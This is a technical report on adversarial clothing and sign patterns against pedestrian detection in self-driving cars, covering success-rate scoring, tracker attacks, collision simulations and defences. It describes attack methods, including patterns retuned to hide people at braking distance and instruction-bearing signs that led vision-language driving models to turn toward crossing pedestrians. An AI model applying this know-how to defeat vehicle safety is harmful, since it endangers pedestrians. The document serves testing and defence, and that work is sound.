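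When trials are scored by whole passes, each pass either succeeds or fails. Suppose a pass succeeds if its longest run of frames without any box would make the tracker delete the person. If the 30 frames without any box form two runs of 15, the pass succeeds against a tracker that deletes people after 6 frames without a box and fails against one that deletes them after 60. The success rate for this pass is therefore 100% or 0%, depending on the tracker.

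In simulated tests of AdvSerial, the effect of patterned clothes depended heavily on the tracker. With the DeepSort tracker, the longest period for which the pedestrian was lost rose from 10 frames in ordinary clothes to 74 in patterned ones. With QDTrack, which also compares the appearance of objects across frames, the longest loss stayed at 13 frames.

### How the overlap rule changes the ranking

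The differences in real data are just as large. These are digital success rates against Faster R-CNN, for patterns tuned on that detector. The first row comes from the AdvReal paper and the others from VFACamou:

| Pattern | Detection needs an IoU of 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvReal | 7% | 44% | 99.6% |
| AdvTexture | 12% | 37% | 62% |
| UV-Attack | 43% | 45% | 47% |
| VFACamou | 93% | 93% | 93% |

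AdvReal appears to succeed almost every time under the usual rule and almost never under the loosest one, because the detector nearly always drew a box on some part of the wearer but hardly ever placed it well. AdvTexture has a higher success rate than UV-Attack at an IoU of 0.5 but a clearly lower one at 0.1. VFACamou's rate barely changes, which suggests that the detector usually drew no confident person box near the wearer.

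An overlap rule can also be too demanding. When Huang and colleagues required an IoU of 0.9, their test counted 71% of simulated people in plain white patches as missed by YOLOv2. At 0.5, it counted fewer than 1% as missed.

The confidence threshold has a similar effect on borderline cases. In one of the digital images from Li and colleagues, a patterned shirt lowered the wearer's score from 0.86 to 0.64. They count the disguise as a failure in that image because their threshold is 0.5, but it would have been a success at a threshold of 0.7.

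A supplier should provide the detector's bounding boxes and confidence scores along with the published rate. With these and the video, a tester can recalculate the rate under another scoring rule in minutes, which can't be done from the published rate alone.

### What the control has to rule out

Plain sheets and random noise sometimes account for most of a disguise's apparent effect. Cao and colleagues tested T-SEA, tuned on YOLOv2, against Faster R-CNN in digital images and found that the pattern mostly damaged the detector's boxes instead of removing them. Average precision was 82.5 with random noise and 53.4 with T-SEA, but the share of images containing a completely undetected person was 23% with noise and 26% with T-SEA.

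An image counts towards that share as a success if the detector misses anyone in it. If each image shows five people and the detector independently misses each of them 10% of the time, 41% of images count as successes. Rates per image are therefore not comparable with rates per person, especially in crowds.

A disguise's success rate also depends on which people are counted. Cao and colleagues treat the boxes that the detector draws on the unaltered image as the correct answer, so they leave out anyone it misses without the disguise. Other trials count everyone present, which adds the detector's ordinary misses to the pattern's measured success.

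Ordinary misses are especially common in bad conditions. In simulated scenes, Huang and colleagues placed AdvSerial clothing 8 to 12 metres from a camera looking down at 60 degrees. These are the success rates for the version tuned on YOLOv5:

| Conditions | Ordinary clothes missed | Patterned clothes missed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 6% | 35% | 29 points |
| Clear night | 31% | 67% | 36 points |
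| Heavy rain | 7% | 28% | 21 points |
| Fog | 26% | 69% | 43 points |
| Fog and rain | 14% | 68% | 54 points |

After subtracting the control, the pattern added 1.5 times as many missed detections in fog with rain as on a clear night. The totals alone make it seem equally effective on a clear night, in fog, and in fog with rain. A tester needs the difference from the control to judge the pattern, but the total still matters for safety, because a person missed at night is in danger whether or not the shirt caused it.

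In the most extreme case, the pattern added only 0.2 percentage points to the success rate. In the same paper's tests on nuScenes driving recordings, AdvReal had a success rate of 36.2% against a detector that combines information over time, compared with 36.0% without any pattern.

### The same patterns in two tests

The AdvReal and AdvSerial papers come from the same research group and share six patterns. Both tested them on YOLOv2 in rendered images, with a detection threshold of 0.5 and a required IoU of 0.5. The AdvReal test placed people 1 to 4 metres from the camera against backgrounds from driving recordings, while the AdvSerial test used backgrounds from elevated roadside cameras:

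| Pattern | Success rate in the AdvReal paper | In the AdvSerial paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white control | 1% | 17% |
| NatPatch | 6% | 69% |
| AdvTshirt | 25% | 50% |
| AdvPatch | 34% | 53% |
| AdvTexture | 56% | 40% |
| T-SEA | 62% | 46% |
| AdvReal | 89% | 54% |

NatPatch moved from last of the six to first. AdvReal lost 35 points, and against YOLOv12, a detector from 2025, it fell from 70% to 7%. The camera angle, the size of the person and the way the pattern covered the clothes could all contribute to these changes, but the papers don't separate their effects. Even within the AdvReal paper, AdvTexture scores 56% against YOLOv2 in one comparison and 26% in another, apparently under the same rule.

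Choosing the pattern with the highest published success rate is a poor way to find the worst case for a particular car. It is safer to run several patterns through the car's own camera and detector, in scenes like those where it will drive, and then test the strongest on a track.

### A checklist for reported success rates

The checklist below applies to any trial with a printed disguise. The last two columns fill it in for the A4-sheet trial and the filmed AdvSerial trials:

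| Question | Best evidence for a car | A4 sheet | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the detector? | The car's own detector, or a current one of similar design | From 2020 | Main results: from 2020 |
| Where was the camera? | On a moving car, at its normal height | In a car at 7 km/h | Fixed, 3 or 5 m up |
| Did the wearer move? | Walking across the car's path | Standing, facing the car | Six movements, with separate rates |
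| Did the makers tune the pattern on the tested detector? | Separate white-box and transfer results | Not stated | Yes, for the main results |
| What were the light and weather? | Day, night with headlights, rain | One road, one time window | Good and poor light on film, weather only in simulation |
| What counted as a miss? | Several thresholds and overlap rules | No detection at all | Confidence or IoU of 0.5 or less, or a wrong label |
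| What did the testers count? | Longest gap and its distance, for every pass | Longest gap | Share of images or frames |
| What was the control? | Same person in plain clothes and with a plain panel | Blank sheet | Ordinary clothes |
| How many people and passes? | Several of each | One person, one result per pattern | Ten posture videos, number of people not stated |

A trial with weaknesses can still be useful, but readers can conclude less from its success rate. For example, if a disguise fooled an old detector in a white-box trial, where its designers had full access to the detector, that is a good reason to test a new detector but not to expect the same success rate.

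The number of people and passes matters more than the number of frames, so a report should give the results for each person and pass before averaging them.

### Conditions that few trials cover

None of the 2025 and 2026 trials described here filmed a patterned pedestrian walking across the path of a car at normal road speed. The A4-sheet trial used a moving car but a motionless person, and AdvSerial used a walking person but a fixed camera. Having both the car and the person move could weaken a pattern, because the viewing distance and the folds in the cloth would keep changing. It could also help hide the wearer, since motion blur makes people harder to detect in any clothes.

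There is also little filmed evidence of how well the disguises work against the newest detectors. The AdvReal paper includes example pictures of its clothing fooling YOLOv12, but its success rates for that detector come from digital tests. Most of the success rates from filmed trials are for detectors released between 2017 and 2020. The main exception is YOLOv8, which was used in the drone trial.

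The trials also provide little evidence about darkness and bad weather. The "poor light" in the AdvReal and AdvSerial trials differs from an unlit road, where low-beam headlights would illuminate the print from the camera's direction. Rain and fog appear only in simulation, so wet fabric and drops on the windscreen remain untested. None of the trials gives separate results for children, wheelchair users or groups in which several people wear the pattern.

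A tester with limited track time should start with one adult crossing at walking pace in three outfits: patterned clothes, plain clothes, and plain clothes with a blank panel. The tester should test each outfit by day and at night on low beams, and start recording while the car is still well beyond its stopping distance.

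## Testing whether a missed detection leads to a missed stop

A disguise that fools the detector in most frames causes a collision only if several other things also go wrong. A tester can check each of them separately.

### The steps from a missed frame to an injury

The argument that a disguise endangers its wearer has six premises. If any of them is false as the car approaches, it no longer follows that the car will hit the wearer.

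| Premise | What would break it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the person in some frames | The disguise works only at other distances, angles or light levels | Label and score of every box on the person |
| It misses them in many frames in a row | A few good frames in between | Length of each gap, and the distance at which it began |
| The tracker drops the person or never starts a track | A tracker that waits longer than the gap lasts | When each track opens and closes |
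| Nothing else reports an obstacle | Lidar, radar, a second camera, or a box with another label in the same place | Output of every sensor |
| The planner does not slow the car | A junction, traffic ahead or another pedestrian nearby | Planned speed, and the reason for any change |
| The distance runs out | Low speed, hard braking, an alert driver, or the person stepping aside | Speed and distance when braking begins |

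A short delay between detection and braking can determine whether the car hits the pedestrian. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h loses track of a disguised pedestrian and detects them again at 15 metres. If it immediately brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 13.8 metres and just avoids them. If the tracker has deleted the person and needs six new detections before the car brakes, the car first travels another 2.8 metres and then hits them at about 17 km/h. At 40 km/h, it would stop with 4 metres to spare despite the same delay.

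It is more reliable to follow the same approaches through all six steps, counting how many ended in a lost track and in how many of those the car failed to slow. Testers should not multiply separate failure rates for the steps, because one cause can produce several failures. Darkness, for instance, makes a person harder for both the camera and the driver to see.

### How likely is a long gap?

Suppose a disguise hides its wearer in 75% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses ten given frames in a row is 0.75 to the power of 10, or about 6%. If the disguise instead works throughout three quarters of all approaches and fails throughout the rest, the chance is 75%. Real disguises fall somewhere in between, depending on how often one miss follows another:

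| Chance that the next frame is also a miss | Chance of missing ten given frames |
|---|---|
| 75% (independent misses) | 6% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 99% | 69% |
| 100% | 75% |

The overall miss rate is 75% in every row, so that rate alone is a poor guide to long gaps. Anyone with a frame-by-frame log can calculate the figure in the left-hand column.

The 6% also applies only to ten particular frames, such as the last ten before the car has to brake. If misses are independent, about 79% of 100-frame approaches contain a gap of at least ten frames, though many of those gaps come too early to matter.

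Once a tracker has dropped a person the detector usually misses, it may take a long time to start a new track. Wang and colleagues, whose stop-sign simulations showed that missed frames only weakly predict missed stops, list Apollo's tracker as needing four detections in a row to start a track and six misses to delete it. If the detector missed the person in 75% of frames, with each miss independent of the others, such a tracker would lose the person after about 18 frames on average. It would then need about 340 frames, or 11 seconds at 30 frames a second, to start a new track.

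### Misses at the braking distance

The published stop-sign patterns failed to make the simulated car run a stop sign mainly because they hid the sign at the wrong distances. Wang and colleagues retuned them for the distances between where the detector first finds the sign and where the car must start braking. They also tuned them on the sign sizes that an approaching camera records, which are mostly small. The share of runs in which the car failed to stop then rose by about 70 percentage points.

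They then did the same with a published T-shirt pattern. These are the shares of runs in which the simulated car hit the pedestrian, with ten runs for each figure:

| Speed | YOLOv2, published | YOLOv2, retuned | YOLOv3, published | YOLOv3, retuned | YOLOv5, published | YOLOv5, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
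| 35 mph | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

The change for YOLOv5 could not have been predicted from the overall miss rate, which rose only from 55% to 61% when averaged over the approach from 45 to 4 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, the miss rate rose from 27% to 68%, while beyond 35 metres it fell from 92% to 63%. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² has to start about 10 metres away at 25 mph and 20 metres away at 35 mph, so the retuned pattern caused more misses at the distances where the car most needed to detect the pedestrian.

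Gentler braking moves that critical stretch further away. At 35 mph, with one of the published stop-sign patterns, the car always stopped when it could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it had to start braking 36 metres away, and it failed to stop in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. *AdROD* (2026), which also simulated an altered stop sign, found that how often an undefended car missed the stop depended mainly on its speed and much less on how many images it processed per second.

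The pedestrian collision rates have two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues added the T-shirt pattern to real video digitally instead of filming a printed shirt. The simulator also dropped each detection independently at random, at the miss rate measured for that stretch of road. At a moderate miss rate, this produces far fewer long gaps in detection than real video would, so the simulation may understate the danger of a pattern that works in only a third of frames. A tester can avoid this second problem by replaying the recorded detections in their original order.

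### Attacks on the tracker

A pattern can also mislead the tracker by shifting the detection box slightly to the side, without hiding anyone for long. When Jia and colleagues manipulated three frames in a row, shifting the box pulled the track off its object nearly every time, while erasing the box did so at most 25% of the time. Erasing the box for so few frames can still work if the car turns while the box is missing, because the box may no longer match the tracker's predicted position when it returns.

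Tracking errors continue after the manipulation ends. Jia and colleagues use a setting from earlier research in which the tracker deletes a track after 60 misses and opens one after 6 detections. At 30 frames a second, the false track can continue in the wrong direction for two seconds, so the car may respond as if an obstacle were moving out of its way. The real object has no track for the first 0.2 seconds after its box returns. Real systems usually use lower thresholds, which shorten both effects. These tests altered recorded video digitally, and the targets were vehicles.

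*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) achieved a similar effect with a printed patch on the back of a real car, succeeding in 77.5% of trials on average. In simulations with Apollo, such patches caused collisions or needless emergency stops at an average rate of 81.3%. The white-box attack required inside knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker. Unlike a shirt on someone crossing the road, though, the back of a car is flat and faces the camera behind it. *PapMOT* (2025) attacked pedestrian trackers with printed patches, but left clothing and driving scenarios to future work.

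Some attacks on trackers use movement instead of a pattern. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) shows how one person can move so that a tracker transfers their identity to someone else. In simulation, this always worked against SORT, a simple tracker that matches boxes by position and predicted motion, and up to 93% of the time against five other trackers. In real-world trials, simpler movements that a person can perform without a computer worked at most 45% of the time.

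The detector still finds both people in such an attack, so the car registers an obstacle in each place. But it may predict one person's path from the other's tracking history, a problem related to the erased tracking history at Tempe. Testers can check for this cheaply by having two people in plain clothes walk close together while one of them speeds up or slows down.

A tracker can score poorly without losing any pedestrians. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) digitally altered images from a simulated car's camera and tested four trackers. The worst result on a common accuracy score was −773%. The score starts at 100% and subtracts missed objects, false boxes and identity switches as a share of the real objects, so −773% means almost nine errors per real object. Most of these errors were small false boxes that the attack had created. To find out whether pedestrians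 disappear, a tester should count lost tracks separately.

### Driving models that plan from images

Some driving systems use a neural network to plan a path directly from sensor data, without giving the planner a list of detected people. Testers of these systems have to compare the network's planned path with what the car does.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. All three used cameras without lidar. Patches designed to stop the car worked against every program. The researchers also tried a patch of random noise on one program, and it had no effect.

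Patches meant to steer the car were less successful. In two of the programs, the patches changed the network's planned direction but did not push the car out of its lane. One program had rules that compared the plan with the car's position and route, and the patch worked once the researchers switched these rules off. In the other, the patch failed even without the rules, probably because of the steering controller. Such safeguards may not help pedestrians, since keeping the car on its route does not stop it from hitting someone standing there.

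*Driving into Danger* by Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2023) is the simulator study that comes closest to testing a hidden pedestrian. They put a pattern on pedestrians' clothing to make TransFuser, a driving program that combines camera and lidar data, speed up and hit the pedestrians. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues criticise the scenario because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which made the pattern look unusually large and kept it in steady view.

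The criticism is fair for pedestrians crossing a road, who are moving and seen side-on. But road workers and police officers sometimes stand in a lane facing traffic, so the scenario is still worth testing. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues add that a single pedestrian standing at the roadside had no effect on their simulated car. This is weak support for their criticism, because they used a different driving program and were trying to make the car stop.

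### Two pedestrians and a false stop sign

*Dynamic Deception*, a study from February 2026, used a print of a red camellia, whose colour and shape resemble those of a stop sign. The researchers adjusted the print until the object detector YOLOv5 classified it as a stop sign in 33% of test images, compared with less than 1% for the unaltered flower. They then tested it in the CARLA driving simulator on SimLingo, a driving program that uses a language model to interpret camera images. Of the 27 driving programs available to them, only SimLingo reliably stopped at stop signs.

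The simulated car approached a junction from which the researchers had removed the stop sign. In early trials, the pattern stopped the car when it covered a real sign or the shirt of an oversized pedestrian, but not when it was on a normal-sized shirt. So the researchers split the pattern between two people, one slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up in the camera's view. In the moving runs, the pair kept pace with the car along the pavement and stopped before the road.

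A run counted as a success if the car came to a complete stop while SimLingo was reporting a stop sign. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs:

| Clothing | One person, still | One person, walking | Two people, still | Two people, walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shirts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaltered flower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with computed pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With only half of the computed pattern visible, the walking pair stopped the car in two or three runs.

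The evidence that walking matters is stronger than the evidence that the computed pattern does. A gap as large as five against none would arise about one time in thirty if walking made no difference, while a gap as large as five against one would arise about one time in seven if clothing made no difference. SimLingo also reported stop signs slightly more often for the walking pair with the unaltered flower than with the computed pattern. Even with no pedestrians, it reported a stop sign about six times per run at this junction.

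The aim was to halt the car with a false stop sign, so the study does not show a pedestrian being hidden. SimLingo reported pedestrians less often when the walking pair wore the computed pattern (1.6 times per run) than when they wore plain shirts (4.6). But the unaltered flower reduced this further, to 0.9, and nobody tested whether the car would have braked for the pair in the road. The failures with one wearer also don't prove that a single person can't hide from a car, because this pattern was not made to hide anyone.

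### A sign that changes the car's decision

A car may also fail to stop for people it has recognised. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied driving software built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In one system, DriveLM, the model answers a series of questions about the scene before choosing an action. The researchers added signs with written instructions to real driving images and checked whether the model chose the action they wanted.

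The signs succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. On new images, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. A smaller model, InternVL, chose the attackers' action 51% of the time with a sign and 33% without one, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

When one scene had no sign, GPT-4o decided to brake to avoid hitting pedestrians or other vehicles. With a sign added, it decided to turn left even though people were crossing, and it still identified the pedestrians in its other answers. A tester who measured only whether the system recognised people would have found nothing wrong. The 81.8% includes results for signs meant to make the car turn or stop, so it is not a rate of driving into pedestrians.

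Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and showed them to a small robot car with another robot car blocking its way. GPT-4o directed the car to proceed in 88% of trials with a sign on the obstacle and in 4% of trials without one. In one case, its output mentioned the risk of a collision but still directed the car to move forward.

In these trials, the models made decisions from still images, and no people took part in the robot test. The models were standard versions without special training for driving. A separate emergency brake might still stop a car when the model decides not to, so testers should record both the model's decision and what the brakes do. They should also include a blank sign to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the sign itself.

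### Evidence from production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published patterns on four popular car models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was about 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the papers that introduced the patterns. But some attacks worked every time against a particular car's sign recognition, so a low average does not show that every model resists them.

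The researchers suggest that memory explains much of the difference. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it remembers the sign and its location until it has driven past. A pattern therefore has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it. When the researchers accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

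This kind of memory would help pedestrians less because they move. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers almost 3 metres in two seconds, so the car has to predict where they have gone. The results for signs are a reason to doubt success rates measured on a detector alone, but they can't show how often a production car would miss a person in patterned clothing.

The track tests of reflective clothing measured whether production cars braked for a pedestrian dummy, but they included no computed patterns. A track test of clothing with such patterns could measure this too, and logging the car's detections, object tracks and brake commands would show which step failed.

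### What simulation leaves out

Simulators let testers study collisions without endangering anyone, but they simplify the conditions that make a disguise work or fail. Wong and colleagues switched off lighting effects on their patches because simulated daylight bleached the colours. This probably made the patches more effective than they would be on a sunny street. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested only in clear weather at midday, so their results don't cover rain or headlights.

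The simulated car may also lack safeguards that a real one has, as in the camera-only simulations by Wang and colleagues. Their tracker settings came from open-source software and published research, and a manufacturer may use different ones. Checks on motion over time could also detect when a person suddenly vanishes from the data. A simulation can also understate the risk if its brakes respond faster than real ones.

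Testers can check how far to trust a simulator by driving the same approach to a plainly dressed dummy on a track and in the simulation. If the car starts braking at clearly different distances, the simulated collision rates for disguises are unreliable too. If the distances agree, testers can use the simulator to try many speeds, gap lengths and crossing angles, then repeat the most dangerous combinations on the track.

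Simulated runs are also easy to repeat far more than ten times. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 26%, while 300 rule out rates above 1%, provided the runs vary as real approaches do.

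## Choosing defences for the camera detector

A manufacturer can make its camera detector harder to fool in four main ways. It can train the detector on computed patterns, erase suspicious patterns before detection, run the detector on many partly covered copies of each image, or add more ordinary variety to the training data. Only the last method targets strollers and reflective workwear. The other three target computed patterns, and most of their test results come from digitally altered images. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are average precision (AP) on people at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

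### Training on disguised people

Adversarial training puts computed patterns into the images from which the detector learns. The usual formula places an attack inside the training loop:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the detector's internal weights, x for a training image, y for the correct boxes and labels, δ for a change an attacker could make to the image, and L for the detector's error. E is the average over all training images. In each round, the software searches for the change that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image.

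*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to printed disguises. It places a patch at a random point inside the box around an object, because a patch in a fixed place would reveal where the box should be. It divides the patch into small squares, keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive, and adds imperceptible noise to the whole image. It leaves about half of the objects without a patch so that the detector keeps learning from those too.

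Training includes the noise because some patterns cover a whole outfit. After training on patches alone, the Faster R-CNN detector scored 1.6 on people in AdvTexture clothing, hardly better than with no defence. Adding the noise raised the score to 24.9, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to about 60. Larger training patches could not replace the noise. In a version with fewer squares, doubling the patch size cut the score on the same clothing from 50.8 to 24.6.

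The next table compares standard training with PBCAT for three detectors. AdvPatch is a square patch, and AdvCaT is clothing that resembles camouflage. Li and colleagues tuned the patterns against each trained detector, so these are white-box results:

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
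| FCOS | Standard | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Standard | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

The gains are large but uneven. FCOS improved by only 4 points against the patch, and DN-DETR still did badly against AdvTexture, so good results with one detector don't show that the method will work for another. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO detectors because the method starts from an adversarially trained network, and none was available for YOLO.

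The effect on ordinary accuracy depends on the images. On photographs of people without a pattern, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 96.2 to 95.4, but on rendered scenes it rose from 86.4 to 92.5. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, 10 hours more than an older form of adversarial training. The method adds no step when the detector runs, so it shouldn't slow the car's response. In four videos of people in patterned clothing, the trained detector found the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no rates.

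An attacker can respond to the training with a new pattern. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested this over several rounds with YOLOv10, alternately computing new patches against the detector and training it on them. Accuracy on people without patches hardly changed. But when each round added only one patch, new patches still lowered the detectors' scores on a stricter version of AP by an average of 10 points more than a plain grey square did.

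When each round used three patches, detectors trained only on the newest patches resisted older ones less well. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set solved this, but new patches still did some damage. The paper concludes that adversarial training is not enough on its own.

### Finding and erasing patches

Patch removal leaves the detector unchanged. A separate program marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, blanks them out or fills them in, and passes the cleaned image to the detector.

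Published methods differ in how they recognise a patch. *Segment and Complete* (2021), or SAC, trains a network to mark patches pixel by pixel, then extends the marked area to a complete shape. The extension is certain to remove the whole patch only if the network's marking was close to correct. Jedi looks for areas with unusually dense, random-looking detail. NAPGuard trains a detector to draw boxes around patches. *PAD* (2024) needs no training on known patches and looks for areas whose content does not fit their surroundings. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and NutNet looks for content that differs statistically from ordinary images.

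Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared such methods on equal terms. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors, and pasted them into photographs of people. The table gives the average score for patches meant to hide people, the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack, and the processing time per image. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h:

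| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – | – |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 s | 47 m |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 s | 0.6 m |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.8 s | 12 m |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.5 s | 6 m |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | About 30 s | Over 400 m |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 s | 1 m |

Faster hardware would shorten these times, but PAD and Jedi are far too slow for a moving car. NutNet is the best of the six on accuracy and nearly the fastest. But it lowered the score of one detector, YOLOv7, from 65.1 to 63.7, so a manufacturer has to test a defence with its own detector.

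The right measure of a defence is how many people the detector still misses, rather than how accurately the defence finds patches, which suppliers sometimes report. NAPGuard located patches much more accurately than any other method, but NutNet left the fewest people undetected despite being only average at locating patches.

Erasing a large patch also erases much of the person. Zheng and colleagues found that large patches were easier to locate but that the detector did worse after removing them. In the extreme case of clothing patterned from collar to ankle, erasing the whole pattern would leave only the person's head, hands and shoes visible to the detector.

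Some defences do little against natural-looking patches. Against one called GNAP, the detector scored 73.5 with or without SAC, and only 81.3 with NAPGuard. However, these patches do less harm to begin with, since a typical garish patch lowered the undefended score to about 34. Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches escape because they are unlike the ones the defences were trained on. Researchers had thought the reason was that these patches contain less fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues measured little difference in detail.

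Driving images are harder for these programs than the usual test photographs. Cao and colleagues measured the share of images in which a detector completely missed at least one person, before and after PAD cleaned the image. On INRIA, a standard set of photographs of people, the share fell from 23% to 18%. On KITTI's street images it rose from 38% to 51%, and on two of three other driving datasets it fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes marked buildings behind the pedestrians. NAPGuard's accuracy at finding patches also fell by half on driving images.

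A removal program can even hide people the detector would otherwise find. When Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them from 3, 6 and 9 metres, PAD, one such program, did worse than many simpler methods because it tended to mistake people for patches. Testers should therefore also run these programs on people in ordinary clothes, including striped, checked and reflective ones.

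This kind of defence can easily miss a newer pattern such as AdvSerial, the 2026 clothing pattern that researchers filmed with roadside cameras. Huang and colleagues ran NAPGuard on 525 real images of each of several patterns. It flagged T-SEA in 378 images, AdvReal in 352 and AdvPatch in 133, but AdvSerial in only one. They did not erase the flagged areas and rerun the detector, but doing so could have helped with AdvSerial in at most one image.

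AdvSerial also worked against the detector that combines information over time, which AdvReal had failed to fool. It raised the share of people the detector missed from 36% without any pattern to 66%. A T-shirt pattern from 2020 did almost as well, at 65%.

### Certified detection and what it guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch of a stated size can hide certain people, whatever its pattern. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works with any ordinary detector. The software draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, blanking out one side of the line in the first copy and the other side in the second. With 30 lines in each direction, this gives 120 copies. The detector runs on the original and every copy, and the software merges the duplicate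 boxes.

Some of the copies will completely blank out any patch of reasonable size. If the detector finds the person in one of those copies, the patch can't affect that result. The merging step is designed to prevent an attacker from using false boxes to remove the correct one.

This method works well against a poster beside a pedestrian but much less well against a patterned shirt. A mask that covers the shirt also has to cover everything above it, below it, or to one side of it. The detector then has to recognise the person from the legs alone, the head alone, or a narrow strip of one side.

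Xiang and colleagues state their guarantee for a single square patch covering 1% of the image. An object counts as certified if no such patch, at any position in a given group of positions, can stop the software from reporting a correctly labelled box that touches the object. These are the shares of objects certified on KITTI, with the detectors set to find 80% of objects when there is no patch:

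| Position of the patch | YOLOR detector | Swin detector |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82% | 69% |
| Close to it | 49% | 44% |
| On it | 10% | 11% |

The bottom row applies to a disguise worn on the body, so the guarantee covers only about one object in ten. The figures combine cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and the share for pedestrians alone is probably lower, because the software certified large objects more often than small ones on another dataset. An earlier method certified 0.7% of objects in the same row.

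The patch size is also a share of the image, not of the person. In an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, a square patch covering 1% measures 96 by 96 pixels. It would completely cover a pedestrian 90 pixels tall, so no defence could certify them. For someone close to the car, the 1% limit is too small. If their bounding box measures 200 by 600 pixels and a patterned jacket fills 30% of it, the jacket covers 3.9% of the image, so a certificate for 1% doesn't apply.

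The promised box may also be of little use, because it needs to touch only a tiny part of the person. Even a box around the whole image would count. On a dataset of everyday photographs, the certified share for patches on the object was 18%, but it fell to about 4% when averaged over all possible requirements for how much of the object the box covers.

The defence barely reduces ordinary accuracy. On KITTI, the YOLOR detector's score, averaged over the three kinds of object, fell from 93.2 to 92.9. The main drawback is speed, because the detector has to process so many copies of each image. With 10 lines in each direction, one graphics processor needed 0.77 seconds per image. Using eight processors and smaller images cut this to 0.04 seconds, or 25 images a second.

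ObjectSeeker, the certified method, also does worse on average against fixed patches than the best removal programs. In a test by Zheng and colleagues with one T-SEA patch per image, YOLOv3 scored 32.2 with no defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. A manufacturer that chooses ObjectSeeker accepts lower average performance in return for a guarantee that covers a few people.

The car also cannot tell which people the proof covers, because the proof requires each person's true position, which only a labelled test image provides. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images that already contain a patch, but only for software that gives a whole image one label, not for detectors. However, ObjectSeeker's proof assumes an attacker who can choose every pixel freely, which is impossible with a printed shirt, so many people without a certificate would still be detected.

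### Adding ordinary variety to the training data

The most direct remedy for everyday disguises is for the manufacturer to film people pushing strollers, wearing reflective workwear or standing partly behind parked cars, label each person separately from any stroller or car, and retrain the detector on the footage. Night recordings of workwear should come from the car's own camera and headlights, because reflective strips look bright only to a camera close to the light source.

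Showing the detector the same few examples more often is cheaper but teaches it less. Suppose 200 of 100,000 labelled pedestrians are pushing strollers. Using their images five times as often raises their share from 0.2% to about 1%, but the training data still contains only 200 people with strollers. The detector may learn to recognise those particular strollers and streets.

The new data should also include the objects without people. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* warns that if too many people in the training images carry a patch, the detector treats the patch as part of a person and reports people who aren't there. The same could happen with workwear, so the recordings should include empty strollers and vests hanging on fences.

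There is much less evidence for this approach than for the defences against patterns. Onyenweaku and colleagues had mixed results with artificially masked pedestrians, and real recordings might work better. Neither ADAC nor AAA compared the same car before and after a software update, so their tests don't show whether retraining fixes the failures with reflective clothing.

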